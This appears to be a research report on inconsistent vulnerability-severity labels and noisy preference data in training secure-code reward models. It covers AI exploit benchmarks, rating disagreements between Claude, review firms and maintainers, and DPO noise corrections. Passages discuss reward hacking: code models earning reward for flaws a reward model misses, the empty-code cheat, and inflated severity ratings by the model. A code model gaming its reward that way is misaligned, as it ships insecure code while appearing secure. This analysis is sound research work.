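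The benchmark, ExploitBench, contains 41 V8 flaws that developers have already fixed, and programs check the results. Mythos Preview was able to run its own code through 21 of them, while none of the other models managed this in the same setup. On ExploitGym, a broader set of 898 fixed flaws, it succeeded on 157 within two hours, compared with 15 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The ExploitGym runs had some security defences switched off, and the models received the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, so a real attacker might find the same flaws harder to use. The next model may also succeed on some of the 741 flaws that Mythos Preview failed to exploit, so those failures don't show that the flaws are safe.

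Observed attacks haven't risen nearly as fast. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, Poireault (2026) reports figures from the security company VulnCheck for the first half of 2026. Only 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI had confirmed attacks, about the same rate as for other vulnerabilities. These flaws may be too new to have been attacked yet. According to Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, the median time from publication to first attack is about 139 days for flaws that attackers eventually use.

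Whether a label stays correct over time therefore depends on which of the four meanings of "exploitable" it uses. Better tools don't change whether a flaw is exploitable in principle, although they may reveal that an expert was wrong about it. A label for a given attacker can change whenever that attacker gets better tools. A label of "no known exploit" or "no observed attack" can become outdated at any time, but it remains true of the day somebody recorded it, provided the dataset includes the date.

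## When the finder, the reviewing firm and the maintainer disagree

A label also depends on who gave it. The person who finds a flaw, the reviewer who checks it and the maintainer who has to fix it know different things about the software. They also have different reasons to call a flaw serious or minor, so they can disagree even when all are careful.

The best public record of these disagreements comes from Anthropic, whose Claude models search open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines up to three severity ratings for each finding. Claude gives one when it first analyses the finding. An outside security firm may then reproduce the flaw and give its own rating. The project's maintainer may also rate it, typically in a public advisory.

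According to Anthropic (2026), the programme had produced 37,966 candidate findings by 2 November 2026. Six firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Maintainers had received 1,862 findings that a firm had checked and 3,225 that no firm had checked.

### The figures from April to November

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported the first figures in April 2026, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Expert contractors chose exactly the same severity as Claude in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level in 98%.

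Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, covers 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all of them from the outside firms, reached these verdicts:

| Reviewers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but below high | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not real | 165 | 9.4% |

Agreement on these findings must have been much lower than in April. If Claude rated a finding high or critical, a reviewer could match that rating only by also choosing high or critical, so exact agreement was at most 69%, even excluding the findings that weren't real.

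Ratings from outside the programme were lower again. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports an analysis by Echo, a software supply chain company, of 27 findings that had received CVEs:

| Severity | Claude's ratings | Ratings by maintainers and independent scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

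The two sides disagreed on the severity of 14 of the 27 flaws, and Claude gave the higher rating for 13 of them. Only one of Claude's eight critical ratings was upheld.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck found a similar gap in Anthropic's public ledger of findings after an August update (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Of the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way, so they must have disagreed on at least 40% of them.

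Anthropic's November dashboard compares Claude with the firms in more detail:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

The ratings match for 88.0% of these 1,868 findings and are within one band for 97.9%. Cohen's kappa works out at 0.78. The dashboard has no such table for maintainers, so the published evidence on each pair is uneven:

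| Pair | Sample | Same band |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and firm | 1,868 findings | 88% |
| Claude and maintainer (Garrity) | Size not given | At most 60% |
| Claude and maintainer or independent scorer (Echo) | 27 CVEs | 48% |
| Firm and maintainer | None published | Unknown |

### What the maintainers of Temporal and MinIO knew

Temporal Server runs long jobs called workflows and keeps different users' workflows apart in namespaces. In one part of the code, the server checked a namespace's ID but used its name, which an attacker could choose, to decide where to act. Claude rated the flaw critical because the attacker could manipulate or delete workflows in another namespace. Temporal gave it a low score of 2.3.

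NVD's *CVE-2026-5199 Detail* gives the conditions behind Temporal's score. The attacker needs write access to a namespace on the same cluster and has to know or guess the victim's workflow IDs. The server must also be configured to give its internal components authority across namespaces.

Claude's own report partly reflects that last condition. Anthropic's ledger entry *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026) traces the attack through an internal service that treats every caller as an administrator. Claude could see from the code what the service does, but Temporal's maintainers knew that an installation might not use it. Claude had only read the code and hadn't reproduced the attack. The entry had no rating from a reviewing firm.

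Temporal probably didn't react to Claude's rating. It published the CVE on 1 April, and according to the ledger, Anthropic sent its report on 8 May. If the ledger is right and the score dates from April, the two ratings are independent.

MinIO stores files across a cluster of servers. Claude rated one of its flaws critical, an outside firm rated it high, and the published rating is medium. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42600 Detail*, an attacker can use the flaw to read files outside the folders MinIO is meant to serve, but can't change anything. The attack requires a token that only someone with the cluster's root password can make.

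The token makes a large difference to the score. Under CVSS 3.1, a read-only network attack like this one scores 7.5 if the attacker needs no privileges and 4.9 if they need high privileges. Neither score is critical, so Claude's rating must rest on another assumption or a different method.

The firm's "high" is easier to defend. The published CVSS 4.0 score is 6.9, which is 0.1 below the high band. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-42600*, a copy of the advisory, adds that single-server installations aren't affected, but every server in a cluster holds the root secret, so an attacker who takes over one server can make the token. How much that matters depends on how well an organisation protects its servers, which neither Claude nor the firm could tell from the code.

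### Why the firms agree with Claude more than the maintainers do

Anthropic says the firms tend to rate flaws lower than Claude does because they take into account the severity rules that maintainers often have, which Claude doesn't see when it rates a flaw.

That fits MinIO, but the firms' ratings aren't much lower overall. In the November table they put 75.5% of findings in the top two bands, and Claude put 76.6% there. They often moved a critical finding down to high and rarely moved anything further. Either the firms use only a little of the maintainers' context, or something else is raising their agreement with Claude.

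One possible explanation is how the findings were selected. Carlini and colleagues sent only the highest-severity bugs to human reviewers, so April's 198 reports weren't a random sample. The November table is also selective. It covers fewer than a third of the findings that firms had confirmed, because the ledger shows severity ratings only after Anthropic has sent a report, and Anthropic prioritizes high and critical findings.

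By May, reviewers had lowered 493 findings that Claude had rated high or critical to below high. The November table contains only 57 such cases. Unless the firms later raised hundreds of ratings, most of the earlier downgrades are missing from the table. A preference for severe findings can't fully explain this, since the table includes 367 findings that Claude and the firms both rated medium. Claude's ratings may also have improved, or the firms may have started to follow them more closely.

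Because the findings are concentrated in the upper bands, the "within one band" figures are almost meaningless. If Claude had rated all 1,868 findings high, it would have been within one band of the firms 97.1% of the time, compared with the actual 97.9%. The exact matches are more informative, because rating everything high would have matched only 65%.

A critical rating can't be raised, so any random error by Claude or a reviewer looks like an overstatement, which also exaggerates how often Claude rates too high. The firms lowered 132 of Claude's 302 critical ratings (44%), while Claude had given lower ratings to only 19 of the 189 findings the firms rated critical (10%). Random errors alone would probably have produced more similar percentages, so Claude seems readier than the firms to call a flaw critical.

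Claude also underrates some flaws. Of the 438 findings it had rated medium or low, the firms raised 38 to high or critical. Reviewers see the highest-rated findings first, so they may never catch many mistakes of this kind.

Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. It isn't clear whether the firms saw Claude's rating, but it was on the report before outside review began, and Anthropic says the reviewers' job is to "re-assess" severity, which suggests they did. Anthropic mentions no step to hide the rating from them.

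Anchoring would help explain why the firms agree with Claude much more often than the CVSS users surveyed by Wunder and colleagues agreed with each other, but the firms' ability to run the code may have contributed too. The firms also start from Claude's description of the flaw, which could influence them even without a rating. Anthropic could measure the rating's effect by removing it from a random half of the reports.

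The three sides may not be rating the same thing. Anthropic's glossary defines severity as the assessor's rating of impact and doesn't mention preconditions, though preconditions lowered the scores for both Temporal and MinIO. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, criticised the company for not publishing CVSS metrics, since without them nobody can tell which metrics the three sides scored differently or whether they use the same method. The criticism is fair and applies to the firms' ratings as much as to Claude's.

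A withdrawn entry in Anthropic's ledger isn't necessarily a false alarm, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and creates a new entry. This makes another of Garrity's criticisms weaker. Garrity questioned Anthropic's claim that more than 91% of reviewed findings were real, after noting that in August the ledger had 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings and only 202 fixed ones.

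A better reason to treat that percentage with caution is that Anthropic counts a finding as real if a firm confirms the bug, even if the bug is outside the project's threat model and the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The curl maintainers would call many such findings "just a bug".

### Why finders rate high, and why Mozilla's rated low

Finders often have a reason to exaggerate. Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, usually pay more for severe ones. In *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug* (2024), maintainers ranked overstated severity fourth among the challenges of reviewing such reports. Anthropic benefits when the AI models it sells find critical flaws, even though it doesn't collect bounties.

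Another explanation doesn't depend on incentives. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) points out that one plausible attack is enough to justify a high score, while a low score requires evidence that nothing worse is possible. A report rarely contains that evidence, and a maintainer is much more likely to have it.

Eight language models, all now outdated, rated the severity of 240 bug bounty reports. However the prompt was worded, every model rated at least 45% of the reports too high. When the prompt included an example report, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws as such.

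A newer model made the same kind of mistake on a report about changing an account's email address without a password. It assumed that the attacker could then take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When Feng and colleagues separated the reporter's claims from the observed effect, the model's score fell to 4.2, but they tried this on only four reports.

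The vendor and the finder had agreed on each label in the answer key, so some labels may reflect the finder's account or bargaining. Three of the four reports in the small test had two published labels that differed.

At Mozilla, the finders' ratings were too low instead. *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources* (Croft, Babar and Li, 2021) compared severity ratings for 2,455 Firefox vulnerability reports from 2011 to 2021. The person who reported the bug nearly always gave the first rating, and Mozilla's security team later gave its own. The first rating was lower in 74% of cases. The rank correlation between the two ratings was 0.346, where 1 would mean that both put the bugs in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated.

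Much of this gap comes from differences between the scales. The bug tracker's scale covers all kinds of bugs and measures how badly a bug disrupts the user's work. A crash with an easy workaround is "normal" on that scale, but the security team might rate it critical if an attacker could use it to take over the browser. The reporters and the security team agreed on only 15% of the largest group of flaws, which includes many memory errors and crashes.

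More experienced reporters, judged by the age of their accounts or the number of patches they had submitted, were more likely to rate a vulnerability differently from the security team. Croft and colleagues suggest that these reporters may have been busier, or that they may have known the software well without knowing much about security.

The low ratings mattered because 94% of the reports received a priority before the security team had assessed them. Vulnerabilities with inconsistent ratings tended to receive a lower priority.

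Security specialists also disagreed with each other. Mozilla's team rated 44% of the flaws higher than the NVD did, though the rank correlation between their ratings was stronger, at 0.624. Mozilla's team was rating flaws in its own browser, while the NVD's analysts have to rate every product on the same scale.

### Whose label a code model should learn

Labels from different organisations aren't interchangeable. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* compares the NVD's scores with those of the organisations that issue CVEs, for 44,180 vulnerabilities that both had scored. For 73% of the issuers, the typical vulnerability had at least one CVSS metric that the issuer and the NVD scored differently. A model's accuracy could fall by 40% when it was trained on one source's scores and tested on another's. Such a model may learn how much risk an organisation tolerates instead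 of how severe a vulnerability is.

The finder's label is useful because every finding has one, including the 31,590 candidates in Anthropic's programme that no firm had reviewed. It also depends mostly on the code, which a model can read. But a model trained on its own ratings can't learn from them that they are too high, and the bounty may influence human finders' labels.

A firm's label is better evidence that a flaw is real, because somebody has reproduced it. Firms also see many projects, so they can apply one standard to all of them. Their labels are therefore reasonable for training a model that ranks flaws across projects, provided the firms didn't just follow the finder's rating.

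The maintainer usually knows the most about how people use the software and what an attacker would need, so the maintainer's label is the natural target for a model that sorts one project's reports. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic says it generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about severity.

Maintainers have their own reasons to skew a rating, though. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days if the severity is high or critical and after 45 days otherwise, unless a patch comes out sooner. A maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high may therefore get 15 more days to fix it. Maintainers' labels are also scarce and follow rules that differ between projects.

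Severity matters less for a model that writes code. The model should check the namespace's name even if the missing check is only a low-severity flaw, so the training signal mainly has to be right about whether the flaw is real. A firm's reproduction of the flaw is good evidence that it is.

A model that rates severity needs the maintainer's reasons along with the label. If it is trained only on Temporal's code and the label "low", it may learn that deleting another user's workflows is a minor problem, which is wrong for a service where any visitor can do it. If the training data also includes the write access, the workflow IDs and the server configuration, the model may learn that the flaw was minor because of these conditions.

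## What inconsistent labels do to preference data and reward models

A developer can build preference pairs for a model that writes code by asking labelers which of two programs is more secure, without collecting severity scores. In the most direct test of this task, the labelers usually couldn't see a difference, though comparing programs sounds easier than rating a flaw.

In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced CodeFavor, a method for training models to predict which of two programs is better. For comparison, they hired 18 software developers to judge the same kinds of pairs, with three developers voting on each pair and the majority deciding the answer. Each security pair consisted of Python code that a static analyser (a tool that scans code without running it) had flagged and a version repaired by the language model GPT-4o.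 The analyser confirmed each repair.

| What the pair tested | Pairs | Source of the right answer | Developers' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | Running tests | 84.9% |
| Efficiency | 352 | Counting processor instructions | 74.9% |
| Security | 207 | Static analyser | 59.7% |

The security score is not far above the 50% a coin toss would get, largely because the developers called 73.9% of the security pairs equally secure and each tie counted as half a point. Working backwards from these figures gives 153 ties, 47 right answers and 7 wrong ones, so the developers were right 87% of the time when they did choose.

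Developers spent an average of 7.8 minutes labeling each pair, and about nine minutes if it tested efficiency or security. Liu and colleagues put the cost at $6.10 per pair, assuming California's minimum wage. If only the 54 decided security pairs are usable, the cost rises to about $23 per usable pair. The inconsistency wasn't apparent from the developers' confidence, which they rated "high" or "very high" on every security pair.

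These developers were generalists, not security specialists. Two-thirds had computer science degrees and nearly all had programmed for more than two years, but Liu and colleagues suggest that judging security may require specialised expertise. The answer key may also be wrong for some pairs, because a static analyser can flag a pattern that is harmless in context, in which case "equally secure" is the right answer. Several language models scored above 95% on the same pairs, perhaps partly because they had learned the patterns that analysers flag.

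### When specialists choose

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 79 master's students and 14 professionals, four of whom evaluate software security for a living. Each participant compared two repairs for each of four real Java vulnerabilities. All the repairs had passed tests and a manual check, so there was no right answer and the study can't measure accuracy.

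It does show what participants considered when choosing a repair. They mentioned security in 45% of their explanations. The professionals mentioned it in only 27%, less often than they mentioned how easy the code was to understand (43%). Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals took security for granted because they had read in the instructions that both repairs passed the tests.

The wording of the question probably mattered too. It asked for the "most appropriate" repair, which leaves room for qualities other than security. Wording also affected models in a test by Liu and colleagues. When they removed the stated criterion from the prompt, the security accuracy of two small models fell from 95% to 83% and from 92% to 74%.

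After each choice, the experimenters told participants that a human had written one repair and a language model the other, although language models had written both. Participants changed their choice 17% of the time when they thought a model had written it and 6% when they thought a human had. The professionals switched in two of 28 cases either way, which is too few to rule out a smaller effect. Developers who collect preference pairs can avoid this problem by hiding who wrote the code.

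In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025), three security experts with an average of 7.3 years' experience labeled 300 pieces of code as secure or insecure. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.79, so specialists can be fairly consistent when they judge one program at a time. Agreement was 94% for injection flaws but 78% for path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. (These percentages seem to compare the experts with automated tools.)

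There seems to be no published study in which a sizeable group of specialists compared pairs of programs with known answers, so we don't know how often they would pick the wrong program.

### Random flips

Random labeling mistakes do limited damage, even when they are fairly common. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward-model formula from the first section, a labeler prefers answer A with probability p = σ(d) when A's reward is d higher than the other answer's, so d = log(p / (1 − p)).

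Now suppose that each label has a probability e of being reversed, whatever the code looks like. A recorded label favours A if the labeler preferred A and no flip occurred, or preferred B and a flip did occur:

- Observed preference = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e = e + (1 − 2e) × p

With a flip rate of 0.2, a true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. A reward model trained on these labels learns a smaller gap between the two answers:

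| True preference for A | Observed preference | True reward gap | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

If the flip rate is below one half, the order stays the same because the observed preference still rises with the true one and is above 50% whenever the true one is. At exactly one half, every pair looks like a tie.

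Flipped labels shrink the gaps between fitted rewards, and the largest gaps shrink the most. If 20% of labels are flipped, no fitted gap can exceed 1.39, however obvious the flaw. This matters when a developer adds the security reward to another reward. If an insecure program earns two more points for speed than a secure one, the true security gap of 2.20 would keep the secure program ahead, but the fitted gap of 1.05 puts the insecure one first.

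A reward model also has to fit many pairs at once. If A beats B by 1.05 and B beats C by 1.05, then A should beat C by 2.10, which is above the limit of 1.39. No set of rewards can match all three observed preferences, so the model can only approximate them.

Random flips also increase the amount of data needed for training. For a close pair, a flip rate of e multiplies the preferred answer's lead over 50% by 1 − 2e, while the random variation in the votes stays about the same. The number of labels needed to detect the lead therefore grows by a factor of about 1 / (1 − 2e)², which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. The increase is larger for clear pairs. If labelers prefer the secure program 90% of the time, a single clean label is right 90% of the time. With 20% flips, a majority vote needs five labels to be right 89% of the time.

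The same formula applies to the ties in the CodeFavor study. If the developers had been forced to choose and had tossed a coin for each tie, about 40% of the 207 labels would have been wrong, and the full set would be worth about as much as eight clean labels. Discarding the ties leaves 54 labels, of which 13% are wrong, and these are worth about 30 clean ones. So a model developer should let labelers record ties. But the labelers couldn't see the flaw in the discarded pairs, and a reward model trained on the rest learns nothing from those pairs.

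### Mistakes that depend on the code

Labelers who don't recognise path traversal will miss it in every pair that contains it. For example, a pair might contain two versions of a function that sends files to visitors, where the secure version has an extra check that stops visitors from getting files outside one folder. Labelers who don't understand the check may see it as clutter. If they choose the secure version 35% of the time, the fitted reward gap (secure minus flawed) is log(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.62, so the flawed version gets the higher reward. Ten times as many labels from the same people would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

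A flawed program could plausibly win such a comparison because it is readable or well commented. In Iannone and colleagues' study, 86% of participants said readability influenced their choices, and 82% said comments did. Liu and colleagues removed comments from their training data because they can make faulty code "sound right". When they left the comments in for both training and testing, one small model's security accuracy fell from 92% to 79%, though another's barely changed.

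*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares the two kinds of mistake directly, using conversations instead of code. The experiment flipped some of the labels in a preference dataset, either at random or depending on the length of the answers. It then trained a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and measured how often the model's implied rewards favoured the right answer:

| Labels flipped | Accuracy, random flips | Accuracy, length-dependent flips |
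|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of the labels according to length did more harm than flipping 40% at random. Dr. DPO, a DPO variant designed to resist noise, handled 10% length-dependent flips well, with an accuracy of 62.1%, but at 40% its accuracy was 44.9%, worse than guessing.

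Automatic labels can contain the same kind of mistake. To train its reward model, *SecCodePRM* compares vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. It labels the changed parts of the vulnerable version as unsafe and everything in the repaired version as safe. If the repair left a second flaw in place, this method mislabels that flaw as safe, and it will repeat the error wherever developers tend to overlook that kind of flaw.

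An accuracy test won't reveal the flaws a reward model misses if the test's labels miss them too. *Themis* collects GitHub commits that look like security fixes and keeps those on which several language models agree. Its largest reward model scores the secure program higher in 94.6% of the benchmark's security pairs, against 78.3% for Athene-RM-70B, one of the stronger older models. But 769 of the 991 security pairs were collected by the same method as the training data. They come from different repositories, so memorisation can't explain the score. Still, if the search or the models that filter the commits miss a type of flaw, it will be missing from both the training data and the test.

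### Training a code model against a blind spot

A reward model's mistakes matter more once a code model trains against it, because training makes high-scoring answers more common. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the starting model. If training reaches the best trade-off between reward and penalty, an answer that scores d higher than another has its odds relative to that answer multiplied by exp(d / β).

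Suppose a code model initially leaves out the folder check in 5% of its answers, and β is 0.2. What happens to those flawed answers depends on the reviewers:

| How often reviewers choose the secure version | Reward gap in its favour | Flawed answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | Less than 0.001% |
| 74% (90% with 20% random flips) | 1.05 | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0 | 5% |
| 35% | −0.62 | 54% |

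Training still nearly eliminates the flaw when some labels are flipped at random. If reviewers can't tell the versions apart, training leaves the flaw as common as before. If they slightly prefer the flawed version, training makes it the usual answer. A weaker penalty increases its share further, to 96% of answers with β at 0.1.

The code model only has to produce a flawed answer occasionally and receive a higher reward for it for this to happen, even if it has no intention to deceive. The table is a prediction from the standard formula, and the actual increase would probably be smaller because real training usually stops before the theoretical optimum. There seems to be no published experiment that trains a code model on security experts' labels and then looks for the flaws those experts miss.

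A further weakness of DPO is that it can raise the probability of an answer that nobody compared with any other, even when every label is right. Yin and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, which a model initially produces with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%. The only label favours the first answer over the second. A model that gives them probabilities of 20%, 0% and 80% satisfies the DPO loss perfectly, because the loss depends only on the two labeled answers. Only the third answer has become more likely, and if it contains a flaw, no label in the dataset counts against it. In their experiments with small code models, the probabilities of both labeled answers did fall during DPO training.

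### Losses that correct for wrong labels

Two common adaptations of DPO allow for wrong labels by assuming that every label has the same known probability e of being reversed. Let L(given) be the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded label, and L(reversed) the loss if that label were reversed.

- Conservative DPO = (1 − e) × L(given) + e × L(reversed)
- Robust DPO = [(1 − e) × L(given) − e × L(reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

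Conservative DPO keeps the model from becoming too confident in any one label. With e at 0.2, the fitted preference can't exceed 80%, even if the labels are unanimous. But the method repeats the shrinkage caused by the flips instead of undoing it. In the earlier example, the flips had already turned a true preference of 90% into 74%. Conservative DPO lowers the target to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 64%, and the reward gap falls from 1.05 to 0.59.

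Robust DPO subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels. Averaged over the flips, its loss equals the loss on clean labels, so with enough data it recovers the original 90% and the gap of 2.20. It can't identify which labels are wrong, and it depends heavily on the assumed flip rate. Suppose the real rate is 20%:

| Assumed flip rate | Recovered preference | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
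| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| 30% | 110%, which is impossible | Grows without limit |

Overestimating the rate of wrong labels is therefore more dangerous than underestimating it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the usual rate between 5% and 20%. The rate for security pairs could be well above that range, since forced choices would have produced about 40% wrong labels in the CodeFavor study.

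Neither loss helps when most reviewers miss the same flaw, and robust DPO can make the problem worse. Suppose a developer corrects for an average flip rate of 20%, but reviewers choose the secure file function only 35% of the time. The correction turns 35% into (0.35 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 25%. The flawed version's advantage in log-odds grows from 0.62 to 1.10, because the method treats some of the correct labels as mistakes.

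### Experiments with noisy preferences

The formulas' predictions hold up reasonably well in experiments. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a small language model on 19,852 general preference pairs after flipping some of the labels at random. An automated judge then compared its answers with those of a model that ordinary DPO had trained on the original labels. A score of 50% means the two were equally good:

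| Training method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Conservative DPO did worse than ordinary DPO even though the researchers gave it the true flip rate, possibly because of its extra shrinkage. Robust DPO recovered part of the loss. The two best methods adjust each pair according to how strongly the model's preferences contradict the label, instead of using one flip rate for the whole dataset.

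In reliability-weighted DPO, each label has a weight w between 0 and 1. A label with a weight of 1 counts in full, one at 0.5 has no effect, and one at 0 counts as reversed. Training starts with every weight at 1 and lowers the weight of a label that strongly contradicts the model. In the language-model experiment, the method lowered the weights of about 30% of the flipped labels, but also 11–13% of the correct ones.

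No method can perfectly identify flipped labels from one label per pair. Luo and colleagues prove that if the true reward gap is d, and flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely beforehand, even someone who knows d will misjudge whether a label was flipped with a probability of at least 1 / (1 + exp(d)). For a gap of 2.20, that is 10%. Some error is unavoidable because, if 90% of experts prefer A, a label for B may be a mistake or the honest opinion of the other 10%. Finding every flipped label in a large dataset would require nearly unanimous preferences on every pair.

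The language-model experiment used only random flips, which are the easier case. In simulations, Luo and colleagues also made the flips depend on a feature of the items, and measured how far the learned preference pointed in the wrong direction. The error was 0.59 for both ordinary and robust DPO, 0.57 for their own method, and 0.15 for a model trained on correct labels. Robust DPO improved the size of the learned preference but not its direction.

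Giving less weight to surprising labels could backfire in security. If most reviewers miss a path traversal flaw, the reward model learns to score the flawed program higher. The weighting would then reduce the influence of the few reviewers who noticed the flaw, because their labels contradict the model most strongly.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) deals with code-dependent mistakes more directly. Its method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from features such as length. It was more accurate than the other methods at every flip rate tested, while conservative and robust DPO were moderately resilient. As Luo and colleagues note, however, its theoretical guarantee holds only if the model of the flips is correct. For security labels, the useful feature would be the type of flaw, and a developer would need some trustworthy labels to learn which types reviewers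 miss. (Models of individual raters, which the section on combining labels covers, have a similar problem.)

### A vulnerability reward model from 2026

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, trained a reward model to classify code as vulnerable or not, then used it to train code models. The labels came from existing vulnerability datasets, including PrimeVul and CrossVul, rather than from people comparing programs for this project. These datasets draw mostly on security fixes.

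The labels in PrimeVul and DiverseVul don't explain why a function is vulnerable, so Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 labeled functions from both datasets and had it write a step-by-step analysis of each. If a label was wrong, GPT-4.1 could have written a convincing argument for it. Risse and colleagues judged 35 of 100 "vulnerable" labels in DiverseVul to be wrong. Unless a filter removed such cases, GPT-4.1 would have had to explain flaws that weren't there.

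On four test sets, the finished model caught 81% of the vulnerable functions on average, and 59% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable. The paper emphasises the F1 score, which combines these two figures. The model scored 67.9%, higher than much larger commercial models. But if half of the test functions are vulnerable, as the results suggest, flagging every function would score 66.7%. On the same assumption, the model flagged nearly 60% of the safe functions. Its verdicts would be about as informative as labels flipped at random almost 40% of the time.

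Even so, training against this reward raised the average share of secure answers on two benchmarks from 48% to 54% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the largest code model tested, and barely changed its functionality score (57% to 56%). This is consistent with random label flips, because a weak signal can still improve a model if training averages over enough answers, and Wu and colleagues had 24,000 prompts.

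The system includes a defence against one obvious way to cheat. Empty code contains no vulnerabilities, so a reward for security alone would favour it. Wu and colleagues also reward the code model for keeping its answer close in length and structure to what it wrote before training. If the formatting is right, the formula gives these totals:

| Answer | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Judged secure, same structure as before | 8 |
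| Judged vulnerable, similar length | 2 |
| Empty | −3 |

The defence works against empty code because the researchers anticipated it. Code with a vulnerability that the reward model misses can still score up to 8 points, six more than if the model had detected it.

Each prompt targets one type of weakness, and the reward model receives the name of that type. A code model that avoids the named weakness but introduces a different one could therefore still earn the full reward. Including the name does make the reward model more accurate, much as a checklist helped the human reviewers in earlier sections. Without it, the reward model's F1 score falls from 67.9% to 64.0%.

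### Does disagreement make a reward unreliable?

The claim that experts disagree about security is weaker than it looks, and so is the inference that a reward built on their labels can't be trusted.

Experts disagree about some questions, including CVSS severity, but the two coders in the Copilot study agreed almost perfectly about whether short programs contained listed weaknesses. We don't know how often experts disagree about preference pairs, and it would be a mistake to assume that they disagree as often as they do about severity.

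Much of the disagreement about severity comes from missing context, and comparing two programs can remove the need for it. In the shop's function, the parameterised query is at least as secure as the original no matter who can use the search box. Context still matters when both programs are flawed. For example, whether leaking every order is worse than letting a customer delete a few depends on the shop.

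The argument also assumes that experts supply the labels directly. In published work their judgement is mostly used indirectly, as in Wu and colleagues' reward model. Replacing the experts with a static analyser or a test would remove their disagreements, but the reward would then not reflect any flaws the tool cannot detect.

Wrong labels don't always ruin a reward model. If 20% of the labels are random mistakes, the model still learns the right ranking, although it needs more data and underestimates how much better one sample is than another. Mistakes that depend on the code can ruin it, and disagreement between reviewers is a poor way to detect them. If all the reviewers overlook path traversal, they agree perfectly, and their labels look cleaner than those of a group in which one person noticed it. To find such a blind spot, a developer would have to give reviewers pairs with known flaws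 and count the misses separately for each type of flaw.

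## What inconsistent labels do to benchmarks

Suppose a benchmark asks whether each function is vulnerable, and its answer key is wrong on a random share e of the questions. A model with true accuracy a scores a point when it and the key are both right. It also scores when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer:

- Measured score = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e = e + (1 − 2e) × a

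If 10% of the key is wrong, the scores come out like this:

| True accuracy | Measured score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% |

A model that scores 97% on a long test of this kind has probably learned some of the answer key's mistakes, since a perfect model would score about 90%. Models still rank in the right order, but every gap between their scores shrinks by a fifth, so telling two models apart takes about 1.6 times as many questions. Random flips in preference data increase the amount of data needed by the same factor.

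A May 2026 correction to *CVE-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on real security patches, shows a similar effect. Five of the benchmark's tests had rejected valid fixes. Correcting them raised each model's score by 3 to 7 points and left the ranking unchanged, but some differences between model families became statistically significant.

### Mistakes that the key and the model share

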